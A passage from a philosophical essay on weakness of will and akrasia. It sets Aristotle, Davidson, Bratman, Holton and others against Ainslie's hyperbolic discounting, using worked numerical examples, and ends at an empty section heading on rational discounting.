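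An economist might see the intemperate man and the akratic man as two kinds of discounter. The intemperate man resembles someone with a steady, very low discount factor δ, who prefers the nearer pleasure even when it is still far off. The akratic man resembles someone whose preference for the nearer pleasure rises sharply when it is close. The resemblance is only partial, because the intemperate man has a conviction about how he ought to live, which a discount factor does not represent.

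Aristotle says more about time in *On the Soul*, Book III, chapter 10. He writes that desires oppose one another when reason and appetite conflict, which happens only in creatures with a sense of time. Reason tells us to hold back because of what is to come, while appetite responds to what is already there. The pleasant thing at hand appears pleasant and good without qualification because we do not look ahead. This is close to the measuring argument of the *Protagoras*, except that Aristotle thinks appetite can move us in its own right. In the *Ethics* he gives a different reason why animals are never akratic: they have no general beliefs, only imagination and memory of particular things. The two passages are compatible, since an animal such as a dog presumably lacks both general beliefs and a sense of the future. But failing to apply a rule is a different error from failing to look ahead,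 and only the second is a mistake about near and distant goods.

Aristotle also distinguishes weak people from impetuous ones. The weak deliberate and reach a conclusion but do not stand by it, while passion carries the impetuous away before they deliberate. He thinks some people can protect themselves by seeing a temptation coming and rousing their reason in advance, just as people who tickle someone else first are not tickled in return. He judges the weak more harshly, because a milder passion defeats them and they had time to think. He compares them to people who get drunk on very little wine. Sam is weak in this sense. Impetuous people are a less clear case of akrasia, since they may have no judgement to go against when they act.

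Aristotle's best example of haste is anger. He says that anger hears reason but mishears it, like a servant who runs out before hearing all his instructions, or a dog that barks at a knock before seeing whether the visitor is a friend. When the angry man judges or imagines that he has been insulted, he boils up at once, as if he had reasoned that one must fight such things. Aristotle finds this less disgraceful than giving in to appetite, because anger follows reason in a way. He calls it akrasia (lack of self-control) only with the qualification "in respect of anger". The angry man goes wrong by cutting his thinking short, and he could do that even if all the goods and evils at stake were equally near in time.

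### Ainslie and the reversal of preference

Ainslie holds that people in general discount hyperbolically, which makes their preferences reverse when a smaller reward is close. This explanation of weakness of will doesn't require drunkenness or missing knowledge.

Suppose that an evening's wine is worth 60 to Sam when he drinks it, and a clear head is worth 100 when he has it a day later. Let k be 1 per day in the hyperbolic formula, A/(1 + kD). On Monday evening, with the bottle open, the wine is worth 60 and the clear head 100/2 = 50, so he drinks. On Sunday evening, the wine was a day away and worth 60/2 = 30, while the clear head was two days away and worth 100/3 = 33.3, so he preferred to stay sober on Monday. The table compares him with an exponential discounter whose δ is 0.5 per day.

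| Days until the wine | Hyperbolic (k = 1): wine against clear head | Exponential (δ = 0.5): wine against clear head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 against 25 | 15 against 12.5 |
| 1 | 30 against 33.3 | 30 against 25 |
| 0 | 60 against 50 | 60 against 50 |

On Monday evening both discounters value the wine at 60 and the clear head at 50. The hyperbolic discounter preferred the clear head until twelve hours before the wine, when both options were worth 40 to him. The exponential discounter always values the wine at 1.2 times the clear head. With a δ of 0.9, he would always choose the clear head, which would be worth 90 against the wine's 60 on Monday and 81 against 54 on Sunday.

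The size of the nearer good also matters. With k at 1 and a day between the goods, anything worth less than 50 never tempts Sam away from a clear head worth 100, and anything worth more than 100 is the better choice from any distance. Between those limits, he prefers the clear head from far enough away but switches to the wine when it is close. So on Ainslie's account, a lesser good is tempting only if its value is close enough to that of the greater one.

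This accounts for much of what Aristotle noticed. Akrasia comes and goes because the nearer good outweighs the later one only for a while. The akratic man regrets what he did because, seen from a distance, the clear head is again the better choice. A person can also give in calmly, as Austin did, because the passage of time is enough to change which good he prefers. As a remedy, Ainslie proposes that people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do on later occasions and make personal rules accordingly, so that willpower becomes a kind of policy.

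### Changing one's mind

Whether any of this is akrasia depends on what the numbers represent. Davidson defines an akratic act (he calls it "incontinent") as one that a person does intentionally, while believing that an alternative is open and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The person must hold that judgement when acting. Davidson notes that someone who decides on one course and then takes another may be vacillating or irrational, but is not necessarily akratic, because he may no longer think the abandoned course better.

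Suppose the table shows how good Sam judges each option to be. He judges sobriety better on Sunday and plans accordingly, then judges wine better on Monday evening and drinks it. He acts on his judgement both times. He has changed his mind, perhaps foolishly, and may change it back the next morning. But Bratman's Sam still thinks, as he drinks, that he would do best to abstain, so no row of the table describes him.

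Economists count some preferences as reversals even when the person has not changed their mind. Callender describes someone who prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, but prefers $110 in two weeks to $100 in one week. The person can hold both preferences at the same time, and Callender asks whether this is a genuine reversal. One would have to ask the person again a week later to find out whether they switch.

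Preference reversal is a much better fit for what Richard Holton calls weakness of will, which he has tried to separate from akrasia. In a 1999 paper, he argued that in the central cases of weakness of will people fail to act on their intentions, whether or not they act against their judgement. He focused on resolutions, which are intentions people form to defeat inclinations they expect to feel later. A runner might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, knowing she will feel lazy by then. If she breaks her leg on Tuesday morning and stays at home, nobody would call her weak. If she stays at home because she feels lazy, she has given up the resolution because of the feeling it was meant to overcome. Holton later defined weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to an inclination it was meant to defeat, a definition quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical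 Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. It might be clearer to call this irresolution.

Irresolution and akrasia can each occur without the other. If Sam persuades himself on Monday evening that he sleeps better after wine, and so abandons his resolution, he is irresolute but not akratic, because he is not acting against his present judgement. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) reports Holton's view that temptation often shifts people's judgement in this way, and the table would describe such a shift well. Yao, in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, describes people who are strong-willed in acting against their own best judgement. A man who thinks revenge is a mistake, but resolves on it anyway and carries it out despite his qualms, is akratic but not irresolute.

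According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre thinks the self-deceiving Sam does worse than the honest one. Both fail to manage themselves, but the honest Sam at least keeps a clear view of his reasons, which she calls a modest accomplishment.

Philosophers have disputed whether Holton described what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. He later tested this with May, and their paper *What in the world is weakness of will?* concluded that neither he nor his critic Alfred Mele had been quite right. They suggest that people apply the term loosely, based on several features at once. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) takes a more Aristotelian view, on which akrasia is the primary failure and Holton's irresolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. This seems right about Sam, who would have no reason to make a resolution on Sunday if he did not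 expect to drink against his judgement on Monday, but less right about someone who expects only that his judgement will waver.

Either way, Ainslie has explained why people abandon plans, but not how they can act against a judgement they still hold.

### Judging one thing and wanting another

Davidson thought the difficulty came from two principles that are hard to deny. The first is that if a person wants to do one thing more than another, believes he is free to do either, and intentionally does one of them, he will do the one he wants more. The second is that if he judges one thing better than another, he wants it more. Together, these principles seem to rule out cases like Sam's. Yet Davidson was certain that akratic actions occur, including some that involve neither compulsion nor clouded judgement.

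Davidson solved the puzzle by comparing practical reasoning with weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red evening sky makes it unlikely. Someone who sees both cannot conclude from the barometer alone that it will probably rain, because he could equally conclude from the sky that it probably won't. He can say only that rain is likely *given the barometer*. Davidson argued that judgements about what to do work the same way. "Better in the light of these reasons" is a conditional judgement, even when the reasons include all those the person has. The two principles concern unconditional judgements that one action is simply better than another. So the akratic person can hold that all his reasons taken together favour abstaining, fail to conclude that abstaining is better, and drink. He does not contradict himself, but he violates what Davidson calls the principle of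 continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

A discounting theorist could use this. Perhaps Sam's reasons, taken together and without regard to delay, favour the clear head by 100 to 60, but because the bottle is close, his unconditional verdict favours drinking by 60 to 50. His all-things-considered judgement and his action would then disagree in the way Davidson allows.

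Bratman devised Sam as a counterexample to Davidson's solution. Sam does reach a conclusion, saying outright that it would be best to abstain, with no sign of reservation. Dewey, in *A Dual Systems Theory of Incontinent Action*, objects instead that the solution makes it hard to explain how better judgements cause people to behave well. If a judgement based on all one's reasons can leave a person unmoved on Monday, it is unclear what it contributes when the person abstains on Tuesday.

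Mele defends clear-eyed akrasia more directly, by giving up the principle that people always want more strongly whatever they judge better. In 1987 he argued that the motivational force of a want can differ from how highly the person values the thing wanted. One of several causes he gives is closeness, since a reward that seems near can move people far more than they think it is worth.

This gives the discounting theorist a better reply, which is to assign separate numbers to judgement and motivation. On both Sunday and Monday, Sam judges that a clear head is worth 100 and the wine 60. The hyperbolic figures describe how strongly each option moves him. On Sunday, the clear head moves him more (33.3 against 30), in line with his judgement, so he sincerely plans to stay sober. On Monday evening, the wine moves him more (60 against 50), so he drinks while thinking it a mistake.

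Once we separate judgement from motivation, akrasia does not require a reversal. Suppose a woman discounts exponentially, with a δ of 0.9 in her judgement and 0.5 in her motivation. On Monday she judges the clear head better than the wine, by 90 to 60, but the wine moves her more, by 60 to 50. On Sunday she already judged the clear head better, by 81 to 54, and the wine already moved her more, by 30 to 25. Neither her judgement nor her motivation ever reverses, and she may never make a plan, yet she acts against her judgement every time. This is a clear case of weakness about near and distant goods, and a theory based only on reversals would miss it.

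Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum object that a desire so contrary to a person's judgement begins to look like an alien force. If Sam is horrified by the wine but drinks it anyway, perhaps he is not acting freely, in which case he is compelled rather than akratic. The objection has some weight for addicts but not much when the margin is 60 to 50, since Austin could have left the second segment on the dish.

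On Mele's picture, it is no longer obvious that Sam has made a mistake about anything, since he has estimated both goods correctly. Encyclopedia.com's *Weakness of the Will* describes a student who freely goes to a party tonight while believing it would be best to study. It locates the irrationality in the conflict between what the student does and what the student has rationally come to believe. The student need not overestimate either good. If so, Socrates' art of measurement would not cure Sam, and a policy for weighing the future would have to change what motivates him.

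Julia Haas thinks weakness of will seems paradoxical because of the way philosophers describe the mind. In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, she notes that philosophers since Davidson have approached it through folk psychology, the everyday explanation of action by beliefs, desires and judgements. Her own solution draws on neuroscientific research in which several brain systems assign values to actions. One works out an action's likely consequences, another stores how well it has worked out in the past, as in habits, and a third supplies built-in responses, such as approaching food or shrinking from a threat. Considered judgements come mainly from the first system, but any of the three can win control of what a person does. On this account, it isn't paradoxical to judge one action better and do another.

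This partly helps the discounting theorist. It explains why motivation and judgement can differ, and a built-in response to food plausibly gets stronger as the food gets nearer. But the discount rate k would then summarise the outcome of a competition between systems, not cause it. A habit can also win that competition for reasons unrelated to how soon anything good will happen.

### The man who brushes his teeth

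Davidson's best-known example is the reverse of Sam's. He has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reasons that his teeth are strong and, at his age, decay slowly, so missing one evening will hardly matter, whereas getting up will spoil his calm and may keep him from sleeping well. He judges that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he wearily gets up and brushes.

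The man in Davidson's example acts intentionally and against his better judgement, so he is akratic. Yet the act he is too weak to resist is the far-sighted one, since it sacrifices comfort now and protects his teeth years later. Davidson wanted to separate weakness of will from the moralist's picture, which sets reason and duty against lively pleasures. He remarks that people often act on principle, politeness or a sense of duty when they judge that pleasure would be the better choice. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that people often choose the nearer good while knowing that it is less valuable, and complains that Mill spoils the point by going on to discuss sensual indulgence and the harm it does to health.

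*On Two Solutions to Akrasia* quotes a similar case from a later paper by Davidson. A man in a park throws a fallen branch off the path and into a hedge. On the tram home, he realises that it may stick out and hurt somebody, so he gets off, goes back and puts the branch back where it was. If we add that he thinks the trip isn't worth the trouble, he too acts akratically, and he does so by giving up his evening to prevent a harm that may later happen to a stranger.

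The discounting theorist can say that these people are also pursuing a near good. Brushing rids the man in bed of a nagging feeling at once, while the bad night's sleep comes later. That may be true of some people who get up to brush, or to check the stove. But the same defence would apply to every case of akrasia, since every akratic person feels some urge and gets some relief from acting on it. If that relief always counts as the near good, akrasia favours the near by definition, and no example could count against the theory.

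A more honest reply is that a person's motives can give the future too much weight as well as too little. By his own judgment, the man in bed should care only slightly about his teeth in twenty years, but the thought of them moves him more than that. This reply keeps the idea that akrasia is a misweighting of near and distant goods, but gives up the idea that the near good always gets too much weight. It also implies that a higher δ doesn't always make people less akratic, since raising this man's δ would send him to the bathroom more often.

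Haas's several systems may explain more simply why the man gets out of bed to brush his teeth. He has brushed them at bedtime thousands of times, and the habit carries a value of its own, whatever he thinks tonight about tooth decay. On this explanation, he overvalues neither the present nor the future. His habit is a policy that serves him well over a lifetime, though it will sometimes get him out of bed when he would do better to stay there.

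### Which cases are about time

We can test a case by imagining that everything at stake arrives at the same moment and asking whether the person would still be tempted. If Sam's headache came with the first glass, he would probably put the cork back. The teenager with the model aeroplane would wait if the wings drooped the moment he touched the tail. The woman with the lump in her neck would find it easier to ring the clinic if the relief of being treated came the same afternoon as the fright. Aristotle mentions a soft man who lets his cloak trail on the ground to avoid the pain of lifting it. He might lift it if the hem got dirty all at once. In these cases the temptation depends on the delay, and discounting describes them well.

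Austin's weakness over the pudding is not a mistake about near and distant goods. If he takes two segments, someone else at the table immediately goes without, and he knows this when he takes them. His temptation sets his own pleasure against someone else's, a kind of conflict that von Wright assigned to consideration, not temperance. The angry man strikes because he has not stopped to find out whether anyone insulted him. Someone who stays at a dull party out of politeness, though he thinks he should go home, gives up a present pleasure without gaining a later one.

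In an example by Jonathan Bennett, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck's judgement rests on the property rights of Jim's owner, and his friendship with Jim overrides it. Neither influences him more or less because it is nearer or further in time. Most readers also think Huck does the right thing, which makes him an awkward example for anyone who takes weakness of will to be a mistake in valuing goods.

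Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily combines both difficulties. Emily has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but whenever she reconsiders, she sets these feelings aside and concludes that she should carry on. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement. Delay matters here, since she is miserable now and the degree is years away, and from outside she looks like a student who could not wait. Arpaly thinks that Emily does what she ought to do. Defenders of the traditional view answer that anyone who acts against her own conclusion has reasoned badly, however well things turn out. Even if they are right about her reasoning, Emily misjudged the near good by undervaluing it for years, each time she decided to stay, rather than by overvaluing it when she quit.

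## Can a standing policy succeed where single choices fail?

A standing policy can succeed where single choices fail, at least for people who discount hyperbolically. On Sunday, Sam preferred to have a clear head tonight, but when the evening comes he drinks the wine. If he instead decides about tonight and all similar evenings together, he may stay sober without changing what he values or how steeply he discounts. George Ainslie calls such policies personal rules. It is fairly easy to explain why they work, but harder to say why Sam should keep to one on an evening when an exception would give him more of what he wants.

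### Deciding several evenings at once

Suppose Sam has the same choice every day, between wine worth 60 that evening and a clear head worth 100 the day after. As before, his k is 1. If he considers tonight alone, the wine wins by 60 to 50. But suppose he decides once for the next four evenings, so that he drinks on all of them or on none. The wine is then 0, 1, 2 and 3 days away, and the clear heads are 1, 2, 3 and 4 days away. Their values now are

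wine: 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125

clear heads: 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3

so he prefers to stay sober. Abstaining loses him 10 tonight, but it gains him 3.3 tomorrow and 5 on each of the two evenings after that, which comes to 13.3. The table shows how the totals change with the number of evenings he decides together, and compares him with an exponential discounter whose δ is 0.5.

| Evenings decided together | Hyperbolic (k = 1): wine against clear heads | Exponential (δ = 0.5): wine against clear heads |
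|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 against 50 | 60 against 50 |
| 2 | 90 against 83.3 | 90 against 75 |
| 3 | 110 against 108.3 | 105 against 87.5 |
| 4 | 125 against 128.3 | 112.5 against 93.8 |
| 10 | 175.7 against 202 | 119.9 against 99.9 |

Bundling never helps the exponential discounter. Over n evenings, the wine is worth 60 × (1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹) and the clear heads are worth 100δ × (1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹). The sum in brackets is the same, so the ratio stays at 60 to 100δ however many evenings he includes. If people find that deciding for a whole month helps them resist, that is some evidence that they do not discount exponentially.

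The table leaves out the most tempting option, which is to drink tonight and start tomorrow. Its value for the four evenings is 60 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 138.3, more than either of the others. Ainslie answers that Sam has no good reason to expect that he will start tomorrow. He will have the same wine and the same excuse then, so he should take what he does tonight as a sign of what he will do tomorrow.

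In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton gives the example of a smoker who wants to give up. For this to work, she must believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she never will if she smokes it. He finds both beliefs doubtful. The first few refusals are easy and the later ones hard, so resisting today is little evidence that she will quit, and many smokers succeed only after several failed attempts.

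If Sam looks far enough ahead, he seems to have a reason to refuse a drink tonight even if he isn't certain that it would ruin his later sobriety. Suppose for simplicity that he will either stay sober on all the remaining evenings or drink on all of them. Over four evenings, abstaining tonight is the better choice only if drinking would lower his chance of later sobriety by more than 75 percentage points (10 divided by 13.3). Over ten evenings, the nine later ones are worth 36.3 to him, so a drop of 28 points would be enough.

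### The price of a personal rule

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie describes several bad side effects of personal rules, most of which follow from how the rules work. Because tonight counts as a sample of all the other nights, a lapse does Sam far more harm than one hangover. It is evidence that he won't keep the rule, and once he stops expecting sober evenings, he has nothing to weigh against tomorrow's wine. He may decide the week is already spoiled and finish the case. So he comes to dread a first lapse far more than the harm in a glass of wine warrants. If he does lapse, he may try to save what is left of the rule by treating the failure as an exception, telling himself that he never could say no at his brother's house. Ainslie thinks people can end up with whole areas of life in which they no longer expect to control themselves.

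Rules also make people rigid. "No wine on weekdays" is easier to keep than "drink sensibly", because on any given evening Sam can persuade himself that another glass is sensible. But he will also apply the rule on the Wednesday his daughter gets engaged, when a glass with her might be worth more to him than a clear head. He may start to care more about whether something counts as a breach than about whether it is worth doing, and he has a motive not to notice his breaches.

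People set similarly clear limits in their moral resolutions. *We don't torture* (Holton, 2017), whose title Bush used as a statement of fact and Obama as a statement of resolve, examines how such resolutions overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces. People typically frame these resolutions in terms of what someone intends, as with torture, murder and theft. An official who has resolved never to torture has less to argue with himself about than one who has resolved to treat prisoners as well as circumstances allow.

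Von Wright's temperate man sometimes takes another helping, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to identify temperance with a personal rule. If the rule allowed this, he could much more easily argue his way around it.

### Resolute choice

Bundling explains why Sam abstains if he believes he will make the same choice on later evenings as he makes tonight. But suppose he knows one exception would do no harm, perhaps because he is moving next week to a country where he cannot buy wine. Several philosophers think it could still be rational for him to keep to his plan.

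McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that, under the standard theory of rational choice, people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", never as a real constraint, and so have to settle for second best. He is writing there about the rules of a society, but he made the same case for one person over time. For Sam, second best might be to remove the temptation by having a neighbour look after the bottle on Monday. Suppose the bother of arranging this makes that evening worse by 5 for Sam.

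| What happens on Monday | Value to Sam on Sunday | Value to Sam on Monday evening |
|---|---|---|
| He drinks the wine | 30 | 60 |
| The neighbour has the bottle and he stays sober | 30.8 | 45 |
| He has the bottle and stays sober anyway | 33.3 | 50 |

If Sam expects to give in, he will take the bottle next door, since 30.8 is more than 30. McClennen calls this sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts his own later conduct and plans around it. A resolute chooser does what he planned, so he doesn't need to move the bottle. On both Sunday and Monday, Sam ranks staying sober with the bottle in the house above staying sober with it next door. McClennen argues that Sam therefore has reason on both days to want to be resolute.

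The difficulty is that the bottle is still on the table on Monday evening. Sam has already avoided the trip next door, and he would now rather have 60 than 50. He can be glad that he was the sort of person who did not need the neighbour and still decide to drink.

David Gauthier argues that people should assess ways of deliberating rather than individual acts. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that intentions and actions are rational if they follow from the correct way of deliberating, and that the correct way is the one that best serves the aim of making one's life go as well as possible. Gauthier proposed that a person should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made it.

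Philosophers most often test this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. An eccentric will pay you an enormous sum if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day and do no other harm. A reliable brain scanner detects the intention, and you are paid before the time comes to drink. By then, drinking can only make you worse off. But if you know that you will see it that way tomorrow, you apparently cannot form the intention tonight. By Gauthier's test you should drink, because being rich and ill for a day is better than never having had the money.

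Sam's policy on wine does worse on the same test. If he keeps it on Monday evening he gets 50, and if he had never made it he would be drinking, which he now values at 60. The policy leaves him worse off by Monday's figures, though better off by Sunday's, 33.3 to 30. So Gauthier's test can't settle cases of temptation until someone decides which day's figures count, which was the original question. The test can help if Sam judges a run of evenings together, because with four or more evenings the policy comes out ahead even by Monday's figures.

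### Where a person stands

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines someone who enjoys both a pleasant dinner and productive work after it. One glass of wine adds to the dinner, and a second makes the work go badly. The diner always prefers a pattern of one-glass dinners to a pattern of two-glass dinners. But for a short time halfway through dinner, the diner prefers two glasses to one *just this once*. Bratman asks whether keeping to a one-glass policy can be rational, judged only by the diner's own ends and values.

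Bratman questions the common assumption that a person's ranking of options at the moment of action has the authority to settle what they should do. He thinks a person's values normally have this authority because they establish where the person stands, by holding the person's thought and action together over time. On his account, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justification when deciding how to act. Someone who values friendship, for example, regularly counts a friend's need for help as a reason to act.

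The diner's sudden preference for a second glass amounts only to an intention to give that glass more weight in this one piece of reasoning. The one-glass policy, by contrast, organises the diner's life over time, so it has the better claim to represent where the diner stands, and keeping to it may be rational.

On its own, that argument would favor standing commitments in too many cases. It would apply to Emily, who quit her chemistry doctorate on impulse, because she also had a long-standing commitment on one side and a momentary inclination on the other. It would also rank a miser's policy of never buying a round above his inclination to be generous one evening. Bratman claims only that the general policy has the stronger case, and he has a separate argument that uses regret.

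Bratman starts from the usefulness of plans. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they do better if their plans resist revision. He infers a presumption in favour of following through, even when someone does stop to reconsider, unless they distrust how the plan came about. Normally, though, ranking an alternative higher at the time defeats this presumption. The one-glass policy can survive such a ranking because the diner knows they would later regret having the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks people who plan normally identify with their later point of view, so this knowledge can deprive the momentary ranking of its authority.

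Regret distinguishes cases that resolute choice treats alike. A person who takes the money and pours the toxin away will not regret it, so Bratman holds that drinking it would be irrational. Emily would probably be relieved to have left, so her policy does not bind her either. The argument gives Aristotle's intemperate man, who has no regrets, no reason to change his ways, which seems accurate. Anyone who thinks the intemperate man ought to change must criticise what he values, which Bratman says goes beyond judging this kind of rationality.

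Regret can depend on when one looks back, however. Sam may regret Monday's wine on Tuesday morning and, at seventy, regret having refused so much of it. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (*Ethics*, 2010), Edward Hinchman gives a counterexample to Bratman's condition and replaces it with self-trust. He still looks back from a point after both the planning and the acting, but he considers how the person who planned and the person who acted were related.

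### Leaving the question closed

Holton agrees with Bratman that an old resolution doesn't count for much once someone has reopened the question. He concentrates on the stage before that, where he argues that willpower is the ability to keep a resolution by refusing to reconsider it.

One of his examples shows why this needs defending. A young, healthy woman who smokes has good reason to give up soon, but this morning's cigarette will do her no noticeable harm and would set her up nicely for the day. She has no reason to forgo it if she has resolved to give up next week, but it seems that she does if she has resolved to give up today. Her resolution alone appears to make the difference. Bratman had called this bootstrapping, because people cannot give themselves a reason to do something merely by intending to do it.

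Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to *reopen the question* when the craving it was meant to defeat prompts her to. It need not give her a reason to refuse the cigarette if she does reopen it. He imagines a people whose god punishes every correct long division. Training themselves to get the answers wrong would be irrational, but avoiding long division would be perfectly sensible, though inconvenient. In his comparison, avoiding long division corresponds to not reconsidering the resolution.

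The smoker cannot just forget about cigarettes, since she has to notice when she is reaching for one. Holton says that she can remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it without suspending it. Walter Mischel's experiments with children provide some support. Some of the children told themselves quietly that they were waiting for two cookies, but those who waited longest mostly sang, covered their eyes or made up games. Children who could see the larger reward did as badly as those who could see the smaller one. That is a little surprising if patience consists in weighing the two rewards correctly, because seeing the better one ought to help.

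Holton also thinks that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle. He cites an experiment in which people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on puzzles. Psychologists have since had serious trouble replicating this effect, and the reviewer of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders what evidence would show that a distinct faculty was involved. Holton's defence of refusing to reconsider does not depend on this view of willpower.

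Liberman raises a more serious problem. In his book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the thing and another not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first. If a craving can corrupt the smoker's judgement about the cigarette, it can presumably also corrupt her judgement about whether to go on ignoring cravings. Holton's best answer, from his discussion of the toxin, is that someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering, so the refusal has to come from deeply ingrained habits. He thinks we likewise expect people who have made a bargain to do their part without deliberating about whether they should. So a momentary act of will is not enough, and the policy starts to resemble a character trait acquired through upbringing and practice.

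### Is it rule-worship?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" when they keep a moral rule even though they know that breaking it would do more good. Bratman worries about "policy worship" for the same reason. If Sam knows that one glass tonight would be better, all things considered, then refusing it because of a policy looks superstitious.

Hurd (2005), in the same symposium as Bratman's paper, raises this objection to rules of every kind. She thinks there are many good reasons to abide by rules, but that the mere existence of a rule is not one of them, and that following a rule is rational only if one is confident of acting on the balance of reasons.

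In *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, Shapiro answers that this way of stating the problem tacitly assumes that people who have adopted a rule remain free to break it and choose to comply each time. He suggests that someone who adopts a rule constrains his future self. If that is right, Sam needs a reason for having adopted the rule but not for refusing tonight's glass, just as he would need no reason to refuse it if he had left the bottle with the neighbour. This fits some people, who truthfully say that they could not bring themselves to break their rule, but not someone who is wavering with the bottle in his hand.

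Sun, by contrast, accepts in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that resolving to do something creates an additional reason to do it, much as promising does. Promises also change what a person ought to do, and nobody objects that they create obligations out of nothing. The usual worry about this comparison is that a promise can be released by the person who receives it, while someone who makes a resolution can release himself whenever he likes. Bales and Handfield (2021) also think that resolutions provide reasons, but only if they were formed rationally, and they allow that it can be rational to abandon them. Their view can therefore accommodate a man who resolves for a bet to go without water for two days, is desperate by the end of the first, and gives up. Holton would call him stubborn if he persisted.

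Another way to escape the objection is to change what one wants. Sam might come to care so much about keeping his resolutions that on Monday evening he most wants to refuse the wine. MacIntosh discusses a similar move for promises and notes that many philosophers would call it bad faith to revise one's aims for such a reason. Holton remarks that a desire for resoluteness strong enough to keep someone resolute by itself would be close to a fetish.

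A person who keeps a policy merely because it is his policy can fairly be accused of rule-worship. The charge is much weaker against Bratman's diner, who keeps hers because she expects to regret breaking it, or against someone with good evidence that his judgement is unreliable after seven in the evening. He expected to think that one more glass would be better tonight, so having the thought gives him little reason to believe it.

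### The novelist's day off

Each of these defences starts from a moment of temptation, but Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that people can fail over a long period without any such moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems perfectly suited to serving them. Its examples include addiction and environmental destruction.

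Tenenbaum's novelist always has a decent excuse for not writing today. Suppose she has given herself a year to write a novel. Twenty days' work will not produce an acceptable one and 250 days' work will, but no single day makes the difference. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality permits her to write on any given day, even though she would prefer not to. It requires her to do so on enough days, but not on any particular one.

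Discounting plays no part in this. The novelist may have a δ of 1 and care about the finished book as much in January as she will in December. She can weigh the book correctly and still not know which days to spend on it. Bundling the days doesn't help either, because she wants to take some of them off.

A decision theorist could object that she should think in terms of chances. If a day off lowers her chance of finishing by a fifth of a percentage point, and finishing is worth 5,000 to her, then the day off is an expected loss of 10, and she should take it only if the beach is worth more than that. Early in the year the loss is probably close to nothing, and it grows as her slack runs out, so someone who could calculate perfectly would know when to stop taking holidays. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but hardly any novelist could make that estimate, so she needs to be able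 to get enough done without it.

Tenenbaum calls this ability the virtue of practical judgment, the capacity to pursue an indefinite end over a long time when nothing settles exactly which steps to take. *Rational Powers in Action V* contrasts it with two vices, inflexibility and procrastination. An inflexible person can pursue such ends only by following very strict policies, and can't enjoy an unexpectedly sunny day in March because she always writes on Wednesdays. A procrastinator fails to carry out even the policies she has. Someone committed to working from nine to seven with a couple of breaks can still easily waste the day, and a stricter timetable would not necessarily help.

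Tenenbaum writes that people procrastinate "not (just)" because they discount the future, so he allows that many do it for Sam's reason as well. The two causes call for different remedies. If the writer puts off her work because she gives today's pleasure too much weight, she should make a rule with a clear boundary and treat each day as a test. If she puts it off because there is never a day on which she has to start, such a rule will get the book written but may make her inflexible. A writer with excellent practical judgment would write about as much and still go to the beach in March.

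### More than one virtue of willpower

Tenenbaum's pair of vices suggests that more willpower is not always better, and Chislenko argues for this directly in *Virtues of Willpower*. He takes willpower to be the ability to resist desires that conflict with one's decisions or with what one is doing. An ability is not a virtue, but he thinks at least three virtues concern willpower. One is a disposition to use it when it is called for. Another, which he calls volitional modesty, is moderation in how much strain one takes on. The third, volitional confidence, is giving the possibility of failure no more attention than it deserves.

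| Virtue | How people fall short of it | How people overdo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to use willpower | Giving in too easily | Pushing on when they should rest |
| Volitional modesty | Overcommitting themselves, or walking into temptation | Taking on too little |
| Volitional confidence | Dwelling on failure and losing heart | Ignoring the chance of failure altogether |

Chislenko does not think a single, complex virtue would serve as well, because people need to know which of the six faults is theirs. A good student who has had a hard semester, with a break-up and illness in the family, may seem to lack willpower when she can't get herself to write a term paper. Chislenko suspects that she has taken on too much and is afraid of failing. Telling her to power through could make things worse. He would instead suggest that she work with friends, take breaks and stop cleaning her room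 for a week or two.

In one study Chislenko cites, psychologists had some people agree or disagree with statements about how tiring mental work is, and others with statements about how energising it can be. The group reminded of their limits did worse on a learning task. Chislenko admits that this research is shaky, and relies mainly on the familiar experience that worrying about giving up makes it harder to continue. He reports that his own will has never been weaker than on days when he worked on the paper.

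Volitional confidence seems to conflict with Ainslie's personal rules, which work because people regard a single lapse as a disaster. Chislenko's distinction between believing something and attending to it partly resolves the conflict. A recovering alcoholic should know that she would probably not stop at one drink, and use that knowledge when deciding which parties to go to, but she does not have to keep thinking about it once she is there. Chislenko imagines that she has trained herself to think about koala bears whenever she wants a drink.

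## Which way of weighing the future is the rational one?

The most defensible way to weigh the future is to give a good the same weight whenever it comes, after allowing for the chance that it never comes and for any change in what it will be worth. Most economists accept any discount rate, provided a person applies the same one to every period of delay, and Callender argues that a rational person need not do even that. This disagreement matters to the idea that temperance and patience are rational policies, because if every way of weighing the future is rational, the glutton's way is too.

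### The case for equal weights

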